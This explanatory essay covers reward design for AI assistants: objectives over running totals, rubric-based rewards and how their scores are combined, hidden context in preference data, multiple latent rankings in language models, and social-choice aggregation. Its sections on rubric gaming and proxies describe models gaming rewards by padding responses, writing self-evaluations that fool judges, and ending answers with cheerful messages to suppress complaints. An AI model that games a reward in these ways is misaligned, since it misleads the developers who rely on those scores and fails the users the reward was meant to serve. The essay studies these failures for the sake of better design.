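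Other functions give other objectives. With f(x) = −|x|, the agent tries to hit a target exactly, and overshooting is as bad as falling short by the same amount. With f(x) = min(x, 0), only shortfalls count. If the designer also picks the right starting stock, the agent then maximises the average of its worst results, such as the worst 5%. This average is a common measure of risk in finance.

The starting stock also lets one trained agent pursue different targets. Ávila Pires and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects apples worth 1 each, with f(x) = −|x|. The best policy is to collect three apples if the starting stock is −3 and two if it is −2. Without the stock, the designer might have to train a separate agent for each number. The researchers also got a single agent to finish the video game Pong with various scores by changing its starting stock. Pong and the small grid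 worlds in their other experiments are simple settings where the designer knows exactly what to count.

A designer can often turn such an objective back into an ordinary reward. If later rewards are not discounted, she can reward each step by f(new stock) − f(old stock). Over a whole run, these rewards add up to f(final stock) − f(starting stock). Because the starting stock is fixed, maximizing this total also maximizes f(final stock). In the coin example, the agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches 10 coins and nothing at any other step. Like rewarding each step by what it adds to the utility of the history, this method rewards changes in utility, but the agent only has to remember one number, its current stock, instead of the whole history.

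In tasks that end within a fixed number of steps and don't discount later rewards, the method covers every objective that averages some function of the final total. It can fail in tasks that can go on forever. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, the agent can either take a point and end the task or wait and earn nothing, and the goal is to finish with more than zero. Waiting one more step does no harm if the agent takes the point afterwards, so at every step the method may rate waiting as highly as taking the point, and an agent that always waits never gets it. Their guarantee for endless tasks therefore excludes functions with a sudden jump, such as the one for the coins.

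Remembering more also makes the task harder to learn. A running total from 0 to 10 and one to ten remaining choices give 110 combinations. Adding two more running totals with eleven levels each raises that to 13,310.

### Preferences about the lottery itself

The stock records what the agent has received, and f assigns a value to each final total. A preference about the spread of possible totals doesn't fit this scheme. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider a designer who wants an agent to finish with a total of 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A policy that always gives 0 and one that always gives 1 are equally far from this target, while an even mixture of the two meets it. Their method requires that a mixture of two equally good results be no better than either, so it can't be used for this target.

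Machina's mother, who preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child, has preferences of the same form. If she tosses a real coin, the state can record the toss, and the reward can be higher for a treat given after a toss. But suppose she cares that each child had an equal chance, and an assistant chooses the child at random internally. The history then records only which child got the treat, and it would be the same if the assistant always picked that child.

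Limits on averages cause a similar problem, as Bowling and colleagues show. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A makes 20 deliveries a day with 10 units, and plan B makes 30 with 12. A is better, because B breaks the limit. Now suppose each plan has a 50% chance of being replaced by a quiet day with 5 deliveries and 8 units. A then averages 12.5 deliveries and 9 units, and B averages 17.5 deliveries and 10 units. Both are within the limit, so B is better. Mixing both plans with the same third option has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

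A running total of energy wouldn't help here, because whether 12 units in a day is acceptable depends on how much the robot would have used if that day had been quiet, and its history doesn't include that. If the designer can accept a fixed daily limit instead, the running total is enough, because she can penalise every unit over the limit.

The method extends slightly beyond expected utility. In tasks of limited length, it can handle a designer who accepts a policy only if it has no chance of finishing below zero. No ordinary reward can express this requirement, even with the stock in the state. The requirement is similar to that of the designer who thought no gain could justify any added probability of an accident.

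### Scoring attributes separately

A language model's judge usually sees the complete response, so the record of earlier steps is already there. The difficulty is that one overall verdict has to cover many attributes at once. Developers therefore write a rubric or checklist for each prompt and have a judge, usually another language model, check the items. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes, s_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, each criterion has a weight w_k, and the reward is

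r(x, y) = Σ w_k s_k(x, y) / Σ w_k.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends checklist items that each cover one aspect of quality and that a judge can check objectively. This should make the judge more consistent, because it no longer has to weigh accuracy against tone each time it compares two responses.

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's overall preferences with its preferences on single checklist items. They took 100 held-out prompts from conversations between users and AI models, each with its own checklist, and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, write several responses to each prompt. Another model, Qwen3-14B, then compared the responses in pairs, either giving one overall preference based on the whole checklist or judging one item at a time. To reduce noise and the effect of position, the researchers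 averaged repeated judgments and presented each pair in both orders. They counted how often the preferences contained a cycle and how often there was no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that beat all the others.

Splitting the checklist reduced both problems but eliminated neither. With enough responses to compare, both ways of judging frequently produced cycles. So some of the inconsistency probably came from weighing attributes against each other, and some arose even within a single attribute. Language models' unreliability on small differences may explain part of it.

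The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. For the split checklist, Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of cycles for each item and averaged these shares. If 10% of items have a cycle, independently of one another, about 65% of ten-item checklists contain at least one cycle.

### How combining the scores can bring cycles back

Even if every item produces a perfect ranking, the designer still has to combine them. Suppose the flat-hunter's assistant compares flats on each attribute separately and gets these rankings:

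| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | X | Y | Z |
| Price | Y | Z | X |
| Distance from work | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on size and distance, Y beats Z on size and price, and Z beats X on price and distance. If the assistant picks whichever flat wins on more attributes, it reproduces her cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox again, with attributes in place of judges. If the assistant instead adds up the weights of the attributes on which each flat wins, the cycle remains unless one attribute has at least half the total weight.

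Zhang and colleagues warn that combining separate judgments with weights can lead to intransitive preferences. This can happen if the designer combines the results of pairwise comparisons, or if the weights change with the pair. It cannot happen if each flat has a fixed score for size, price and distance and the weights stay the same, because every flat then gets a single total. But with fixed totals, the assistant overrides at least one of the flat-hunter's three choices, and the weights determine which. Zhang and colleagues avoid fixed weights by training the model on whichever item it currently does worst on.

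A weighted sum also lets a response make up for a serious failure with minor successes. Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of six pieces of general advice. A response with all the general advice but no mention of an ambulance scores 6, while one that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a model on medical rubrics of this kind raised its rubric scores but made its answers less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by separate criteria from physicians.

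The proposed remedy is to put related criteria into groups and award points for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. A response that gives six pieces of advice but leaves out the ambulance would then earn nothing from a group that requires both. Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss, while making answers shorter recovered almost none, so the way the designer combined the criteria caused part of the harm. Grouping doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the theorem is about combining the averages of several rewards, and a rule that scores one complete response is itself a reward function.

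### From objectives to reward terms

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for choosing which attributes to score, meant for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. The designer lists everything the system should do and asks why each item matters, until she reaches objectives that matter for their own sake. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. She then chooses a measurement for each objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds or its price in dollars. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as the measurement for avoiding collisions, although a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would score badly on it.

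The designer usually starts with more variables than the reward function needs, and each takes resources to measure. To narrow them down, she draws a graph of which variables cause which. A variable doesn't need its own term if the chosen terms already cover all its direct causes, so an algorithm finds the set that covers everything she cares about and takes the fewest resources to measure. This reduces the measurement needed, but it depends on the graph being complete. For example, if collisions have causes other than speed and following distance, a car can do well on both and still crash.

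The procedure sets the weights by having a person choose between hypothetical trips. Suppose saving a minute is worth between $0 and $1 to her. If she would pay $5 to arrive ten minutes earlier, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to her, and the next question can test whether it is worth 75 cents. Seven such questions narrow the range to less than a cent. With more terms, each answer rules out about half of the remaining combinations of weights, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

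Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers never conflict. The answers can't conflict because the procedure includes only questions to which either answer would fit some of the remaining weights. For the same reason, the procedure can't reveal that a person's preferences don't fit a weighted sum at all. The flat-hunter would get a precise set of weights and never learn that they contradict one of her choices. A designer who wants to check whether a weighted sum fits should also ask some questions whose answers the weights already predict.

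Learning the attributes from comparisons, without naming them first, requires more information from the data. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the judge say that two options are incomparable, as when one drive is faster and the other safer, and infer several rewards at once. With a single reward, the loss minimized in fitting the Bradley–Terry formula is bowl-shaped, so every downhill path leads to the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more rewards, no model that meets their basic requirements has a loss of this shape. The search can therefore settle on a poor fit, and their bound on the error includes a part that doesn't shrink as the data grow. They also assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are. Finding the smallest number that would explain a set of comparisons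 is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

### New attributes to game

The judge can make mistakes on any attribute it scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the true quality of the response plus a bias plus random noise. The bias includes extra credit for long answers, flattery, and statements in the response that it is good. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias instead of the quality.

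Nobody can observe true quality directly, so *Rubric Dropout* compares the training judge with a stronger one from a different model family. Every 20 training steps, both judges score the current model's responses to prompts unlike those in training. If the training judge always scores responses too high by the same amount, the gap between the two scores stays constant. A widening gap suggests that the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without a matching improvement in quality. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so a steady gap doesn't prove that the responses are good.

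The tricks that models learn depend on what the rubric rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that pad their responses to satisfy criteria about completeness. In the early checklist experiments, models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers. The researchers added criteria against this, but a judge has to apply those criteria too.

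Shi and Knox recommend using several different measures for each objective, so that a system can game all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wanted. With a weighted sum, however, the system can benefit from gaming just one. If one of ten equally weighted measures is easy to game, the system can gain up to a tenth of the total reward without improving anything. Several measures protect better if the response has to satisfy them together, as in the grouped medical rubrics.

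## What happens when the attributes cannot be observed?

A reward function can include a running total of coins because the total is recorded, but there is no such record of a person's homesickness or the regret of someone who turned down a sure million. An assistant sees what a person chose and what else was on offer, and has to infer the rest. Different hidden attributes can lead to the same choices, and so can an attitude to risk that involves no hidden attribute.

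### Regret or a dislike of risk?

Buchak thinks the Allais choices are rational as they stand, so she changes the theory instead of the description of the outcomes. Suppose a gamble has outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least xᵢ. Her rule, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* states it, is to choose the option with the highest risk-weighted expected utility:

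REU = Σ r(Pᵢ) (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁))

The first term is the utility of the worst outcome, and the function r sets the weight of each improvement on it. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility, as Pettigrew points out in *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014). Rhoda's version, r(p) = p², gives a 10% chance of an improvement a weight of 1%.

With r(p) = p² and the same utilities as before, 0 for nothing, 1 for $1m and 1.5 for $5m, the Allais lotteries score:

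A = 1

B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.985

C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

D = 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015

A beats B and D beats C, with no penalty for regret. Under expected utility, the 1% risk of nothing lowers B's value by 0.01 and the chance of $5m raises it by 0.05. Here the risk lowers it by about 0.02 and the chance of $5m raises it by only 0.005.

The same choices therefore fit both a hidden feeling of regret and an attitude to risk. Which explanation is right doesn't matter if an assistant only has to repeat the choices, but it does if the assistant is choosing for someone who will never learn that she could have had a sure million. If she was avoiding painful regret, secrecy makes B the better choice, at 1.04, as before. If she weights probabilities by p², secrecy makes no difference and the assistant should take A.

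Observing more choices doesn't always help distinguish regret from a risk attitude. With a regret penalty of 5, she should accept B once the chance of winning nothing falls below 1 in 120. With r(p) = p² and no regret, the chance has to fall below about 1 in 400. If the assistant finds that she switches at 1 in 400, her choices fit the risk attitude, but they also fit a regret penalty of 19. Unless the designer fixed the penalty beforehand, the designer has learned how large it would have to be, but not whether it exists.

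### What ordinary training does with hidden context

The data that developers use to train language models has similar gaps. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the data, such as who the judge was, what instructions she had, what day it was, or a momentary lapse. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The reward model has no data on users' incomes, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

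Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks responses by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, provided the judges compare every pair equally often. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other responses. The count does not measure how much better the winner was. Suppose 60% of judgments favour response A by 0.1 units of utility and 40% favour response B by 1 unit. A wins most of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, but B is better on average by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the 60% had favoured A by 1 and the 40% had favoured B by 0.1, A would have been better by 0.56, but the data would have been the same. No way of fitting the data could therefore get both cases right. The paper also proves that, in general, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

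The rewards of A and B can also depend on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its count is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. Training therefore favours B, but it would favour A if C were not in the dataset. The majority could make training favour A by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's count to 0.4.

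The Borda count can be a reasonable way to combine judgments. If hidden context adds independent random error of the same kind to every response, the Borda ranking normally matches the ranking by average utility. The Borda count also limits the influence of people with very strong preferences. This is bad for the students who need a grant, but a designer might want it if the strong preferences belonged to a small group of fanatics.

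Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, using the same formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices. The other predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the data affects how good a response looks. To measure this for a whole dataset, they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' average scores.

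The researchers tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Judges had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, and 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two without labels. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. So both versions detected the missing label, though a low r² doesn't show what is missing. The level of r² means little by itself, since the two versions gave 0.89 and 0.63 for the same helpfulness comparisons.

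The distributions also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of its distribution cut this to 13% in the better of the two versions. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless questions fell only from 68% to 66%. An answer that is both very helpful and very harmful has a wide distribution, so its 1st-percentile score is low even though nobody recorded which judges cared about harm.

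### Several rankings inside one model

When the judge is a language model, the hidden context may be inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues treated a model's inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven models with downloadable weights. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities has more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that also supplied human answers. The researchers used four wordings of each question, showed the items in both orders, and labelled them with random letters.

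Their test uses a condition that any single ranking with independent noise must meet. If a model picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 70% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 70% of the time. The researchers measured the average shortfall from this condition, then compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets generated from one ranking plus noise. They didn't assume Bradley–Terry or any other formula for the noise, although they approximated the gaps between items' scores by the gaps between the items' Borda counts.

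The real shortfall was too large in nearly every case. It stayed too large when the wording and order were held fixed, so the models weren't just reacting to changes in those. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each comparison, the language model picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then either tosses a coin, with probability αₖ, or follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ranking's scores θₖ. The chance of choosing x over y is therefore

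P(x ≻ y) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))].

The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 2 for two equally common rankings and closer to 1 if one of them is rare. An asterisk marks fits that the researchers flag as unreliable because the estimation did not converge properly.

| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
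| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

On the Moral Machine, the most common human ranking, with a weight of 59%, protects children and pregnant women. A second, with a weight of 26%, protects doctors, executives and people who obey the law, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking, which resembles the first. A developer who averaged the human answers would get a ranking that misrepresents both groups of respondents.

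However, a second ranking needn't reflect a second set of values. Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B puts it 41st in its most common ranking and 3rd in two others, which together account for 41% of its answers. A designer should correct a persistent mistake like this but might want to preserve a real disagreement about whom to save, and the fitted rankings look the same in both cases.

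To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers held back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. But it doesn't explain all the inconsistency. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, it found just one ranking even though the earlier test had found too many violations. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had one of the largest excesses. Noise that affects several items together might be responsible, and Chawla and colleagues say their method can't distinguish such noise from multiple rankings.

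They also tested the method on answers simulated from known rankings. It recovered a single ranking almost perfectly. With five rankings, it recovered the most common one well but the rare ones less accurately. It failed when there were many similar rankings or when most answers were random. They report that it works for up to four rankings, but they tested only one, two, three and five. The counts of 4.89 and 4.86 are the least trustworthy in the table because they are close to both the maximum the fit allowed and the number at which recovery gets worse.

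### What comparisons cannot reveal

Even unlimited data may not show what kinds of judges there are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof. Suppose each judge makes one comparison, and half of the judges have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. If the first half score one response higher than another by d, the second half score it lower by d. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a random judge prefers it is

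½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½,

whatever d is. The data would be the same if nobody cared at all.

This problem affects the rankings that Chawla and colleagues found, because their fit uses only the number of times each item beat each other item. Suppose a judge follows a ranking 70% of the time and its exact reverse 30% of the time. Her chance of choosing x over y is 0.7σ(d) + 0.3σ(−d), which equals 0.3 + 0.4σ(d). A judge who follows the ranking 40% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin has the same chance. The second human ranking on the Moral Machine partly reverses the first, so some of its 26% could come from people answering at random. The simulations don't rule this out, because they used only unrelated or similar rankings, never opposed ones.

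Asking each judge to choose among three responses can help reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons hide. Suppose half of the judges score a cautious, a balanced and a bold answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. In pairwise comparisons, each answer wins half the time, just as it would if all the judges were indifferent. But if each judge picks her favourite of the three, the balanced answer wins only about 12% of the time and the others about 44% each, whereas indifferent judges would pick each answer a third of the time.

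Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from economics to show that, under certain conditions, the distribution of tastes can be identified when many people each choose once among three responses. Each person's reward must be a weighted sum of features the designer already knows, so the method can reveal that people give different weights to boldness but not an attribute the designer never thought of. The responses must also vary enough in those features. Finally, what a person sees must be unrelated to her tastes, which often fails in practice, since students who need a grant are more likely to ask about grants. Many varied comparisons from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

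In their simulation, each judge had one of three personalities and made one choice of a phrase that described them. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. One method sorted judges into types while training a model for each type. For the two opposed groups, it predicted choices with 52% and 55% accuracy from pairs, and 58% for both from triples. When the true types were known, accuracy was 76% and 77%. For the third group, accuracy was slightly lower with triples (63%) than with pairs (65%). The third option therefore helped with the opposed groups, as expected from the theory, but a single choice still reveals little about any one person.

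Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show what designers can learn by asking the same person twice and by letting her say that she has no preference. Suppose a large group splits evenly between two responses. There are at least three possible explanations:

| | Two judges disagree | One judge, asked twice, disagrees with herself | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
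| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer each response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If the designer collects only one forced choice from each anonymous judge, she sees only the first column and can't tell the explanations apart. Asking each judge again identifies the lasting split. More generally, the gap between the first two columns is half the variance between judges in how they lean, on a scale from −1 to 1. Allowing "no preference" as an answer distinguishes the other two cases. The designer should average out the wavering, give the two lasting groups different answers, and ask for more information if nobody has a preference.

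These results assume that a judge's second answer doesn't depend on her first, except through her settled tastes. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, wavering will look like a lasting split. A designer who asked twice in one sitting would also mistake location for taste in the adviser who preferred whichever building was nearer, because she would give the same answer both times but a different one on another day.

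Two answers to different questions can also help if they come from the same person. Shirali and colleagues' *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the usual kinds of estimator can't determine from anonymous comparisons how much the difference in reward between two responses varies from person to person. Pairs of answers from the same person make this estimate possible. The result is also relevant to the distributions that Siththaranjan and colleagues' method learns, because their widths depend partly on the method's assumption that the scores of the two responses vary independently.

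Ties also indicate how strong a preference is. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. When two models were closely matched, the median share of ties was 21%, and ties became rarer as the gap between models grew. Discarding ties makes close contests look more decisive. If 36 judges choose A, 24 choose B and 40 call it a tie, A wins 60% of the votes left after discarding ties, but 56% if each tie counts as half a vote for each side.

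A single "tie" button still merges people who find two responses equally good with people who can't weigh one against the other. Drago and colleagues separate the two groups by allowing the answer "incomparable". A judge may give that answer because the question is unclear, in which case the designer should rewrite it, or because her objectives conflict, in which case the designer learns that there is more than one attribute to find.

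### When the AI produces the sign

A designer who can't observe an attribute may reward a proxy, which is something that usually goes with it. Complaints could be a proxy for regret, and an answer's length could be a proxy for its thoroughness. The proxy may be accurate when she first checks it, but a system trained to improve the proxy can do so without improving the attribute, as models do when they game rubrics.

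Suppose 30% of an assistant's users regret its recommendations, and half of those complain, so the complaint rate is 15%. If the assistant asked better questions before recommending anything, regret would fall to 20% and complaints to 10%. If it instead ended every recommendation with a cheerful message, regret would stay at 30%, but half of the users who would have complained would decide not to, so complaints would fall to 7.5%. A system trained to reduce complaints will learn to send the cheerful message, even though complaints were a good sign of regret before training.

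Raheja and Pochhi describe a typical pattern in which the proxy reward keeps rising as training moves a model further from where it started, while the true reward rises at first and then falls. The penalty for moving away from the original model can stop training before the damage gets serious, but whoever sets its strength can't see where the true reward peaks if the attribute is unobservable.

Facts can be as easy to fake as feelings. If Maurice's assistant treats staying at home as cowardly unless a doctor has forbidden him to climb, it can improve its score by finding a doctor who will forbid it. If the reward for fairness requires a recorded coin toss, the assistant can keep tossing until the child it favours wins and record only that toss. A designer can guard against this by recording how the sign came about, for instance by having someone else toss the coin, but she can't do the same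 for a feeling.

### Reasons, experiments and uncertainty

The easiest remedy is to ask people why they made their choices. Maurice and Mauricette make the same three choices, but one question would tell them apart. People's reasons can also suggest an attribute that the designer hadn't considered, which fitting a model to their choices can't do. Reasons are weaker evidence about how much an attribute matters, and they can be ambiguous. Someone who says "I'd never forgive myself if I lost the million" may be describing a feeling she wants to avoid, a principle about giving up certainties, or a general dislike of risk.

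Experiments can separate these by changing one thing at a time. In one, ticket 100 pays nothing under both A and B, so choosing B no longer means giving up a sure thing. Expected utility then requires anyone who prefers D to C to prefer B to A, whatever her utilities are. With r(p) = p², A still has the higher value, 0.980 to 0.965. In a second experiment, the subject could choose on behalf of someone who will never hear about the rejected lottery.

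| Why she chose A over B | Ticket 100 pays nothing | Nobody will learn what she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Painful regret | B | B |
| Objects to refusing a certainty | B | A |
| Risk attitude, r(p) = p² | A | A |

Each of the three explanations implies a different pattern. The second experiment is harder to interpret, because people may take more or fewer risks with someone else's money than with their own. The first could also mislead the designer, because someone who minds refusing a 99% chance almost as much as refusing a certainty would behave as if she had the risk attitude. Experiments also take people's time, and nobody can offer real millions, so the designer has to hope that people choose over small or imaginary sums as they would over large, real ones.

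An assistant can also consider several explanations and give each a probability. Often it won't need to decide between them. If the person will know what she refused, for example, A is the better choice under all three. If she will never know, B is better than A by 0.04 if she was avoiding painful regret, and worse by 0.015 if she has the risk attitude. If the assistant considers only these two explanations and thinks them equally likely, B is better by about 0.0125 on average. But if it judges each option by its lowest score under either explanation, roughly as the cautious score for jailbreaks did, A is better, since A is worth 1 either way and B might be worth only 0.985. So the designer still has to choose how cautious the assistant should be about its own uncertainty. Averaging also assumes that the two scores are on the same scale, which is plausible here only because both calculations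 use the same utilities for money.

Uncertainty is most useful for deciding when to ask the person for their reasons. In this example, knowing the right explanation would save the averaging assistant about 0.0075 on average, or less than 1% of the difference between winning nothing and winning $1m. That justifies a short question when the prize is $1m, but not when it is something small like a lunch. But the calculation covers only the explanations on the assistant's list. If the person's real reason isn't on the list, observing more choices can make the assistant increasingly sure of a wrong explanation, and it will then stop asking. The designer should therefore also check whether the best explanation on the list predicts new choices well, and go back to asking for reasons if it doesn't.

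## Who decides which attributes count when people disagree?

A clinic uses an AI assistant to allot its few open appointments. One is left today, and two patients, Carla and Dan, want it. Seeing a doctor would spare Carla ten days of illness and Dan eight. Some people think the assistant should draw lots, because Dan ought to have a chance too. Others care only about who gets treated, and they would give the appointment to Carla. Drawing lots would prevent nine days of illness on average, one fewer than choosing Carla, so the assistant should do it only if an equal chance is worth more than preventing one day of illness.

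The assistant needs to settle this disagreement only when someone has to give something up for fairness. If Carla and Dan were equally ill, people who look only at the result would be indifferent between drawing lots and choosing a patient directly, and everyone else would prefer the draw, so the assistant could draw lots.

### Three kinds of dispute

People can disagree about whether an attribute is present. Suppose the assistant texts both patients and draws only among those who reply within ten minutes. Dan, who was asleep, may say the draw wasn't fair. The assistant's log could settle some disputes like this, but not all. Two people can know everything about Maurice's fears and still disagree about whether staying at home was cowardly, because they mean different things by the word.

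People can also agree that the draw was fair and disagree about whether that matters. If Carla wins, she gets the same treatment as if the assistant had picked her, so someone who looks only at results sees no difference, and a log showing that the draw was fair won't change their mind. The designer can still find out how much people value a draw by asking how many days of illness they would accept to have one.

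Finally, people can agree that an attribute is present and that someone cares about it, but disagree about whether an AI may act on it. Suppose a patient asks for a doctor of her own ethnicity. She may want someone who speaks her language, have suffered abuse from an earlier doctor, or dislike other ethnic groups. Asking how strongly she feels won't settle whether the clinic should agree, because holding a prejudice more strongly doesn't make it a better reason.

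### Taking people at their word

Mamou would let the person choosing decide which attributes count. That suits Maurice's choice of holiday, which affects hardly anyone else. It doesn't work for the appointment, because Carla and Dan may disagree about which attributes count. A draw raises Dan's chance from zero to a half and lowers Carla's from certainty to a half, so each has a reason to claim to hold the principle that helps them.

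People's answers also depend on the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish what would be good for a person from what she thinks is best overall. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't mean they think the model should be allowed to write them. The questions "Would you like to be seen today?" and "How should the clinic choose?" differ in the same way. A person's answers can also change over time. Rodemann and colleagues cite a finding that people's preferences in conversations with language models differ from those they stated beforehand in a survey.

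### Filtering preferences

Broome's justifiers are one kind of filter, since they exclude differences that give nobody a good reason to prefer one outcome to another. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a filter for antisocial preferences. He was a utilitarian who wanted to count everyone's preferences equally, except those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The political theorist Robert Goodin defended a similar practice, which he called laundering preferences. If a patient asked to avoid certain doctors out of dislike, an assistant with such a filter would refuse her request, however much the refusal upset her.

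The usual objection, that filtering is paternalistic, is a good one against an adviser who ignores Herb's hatred of certain shares for his own good. It has less force when the clinic refuses the patient's request, because the refusal protects the doctors. A more practical difficulty is that the filter should sort preferences by their reasons, but the assistant sees only requests. Blocking every request that mentions ethnicity would also block the one from the patient who suffered abuse. If the assistant asks for reasons, prejudiced patients will learn which reasons to give.

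A filter also can't settle whether a fair draw matters. Broome would let fairness count if it makes the outcome better, but the town disagrees about whether it does. Rodemann and colleagues propose aligning AI with stated axioms, which at least lets people read the standard and object to it, though someone still has to choose the axioms.

### Voting on attributes

Researchers who want an AI to add up everyone's preferences often appeal to a theorem of Harsanyi's, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticise. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that the AI's do too, and that people agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the AI prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone does. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs,

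U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

with weights that don't depend on x. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people she would turn out to be should think each equally likely.

Suppose Carla's utility is 10 if she gets the appointment and Dan's is 8 if he does, and both are otherwise 0. With equal weights, choosing Carla scores 10 and drawing lots scores 9. The sum counts fairness only if people include it in their own utilities. If 100 residents each value a draw at 0.02, the draw's score rises to 11, making it the better option. But by the same arithmetic, the slight prejudices of 100 residents could outweigh a patient's health, so anyone who adds up preferences this way has a strong reason to filter them first.

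Voting rules need only rankings, so developers don't have to put Carla's and Dan's utilities on a common scale. Vincent Conitzer and others argued in a 2024 position paper that AI developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of such rules. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey the work since then in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They point out that ordinary reward learning works roughly like a Borda count, so it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. If developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the rewards, as many do, the rule becomes Copeland's, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. Developers are therefore choosing a voting rule even if they don't mean to. They could instead hold an open vote on the attributes themselves.

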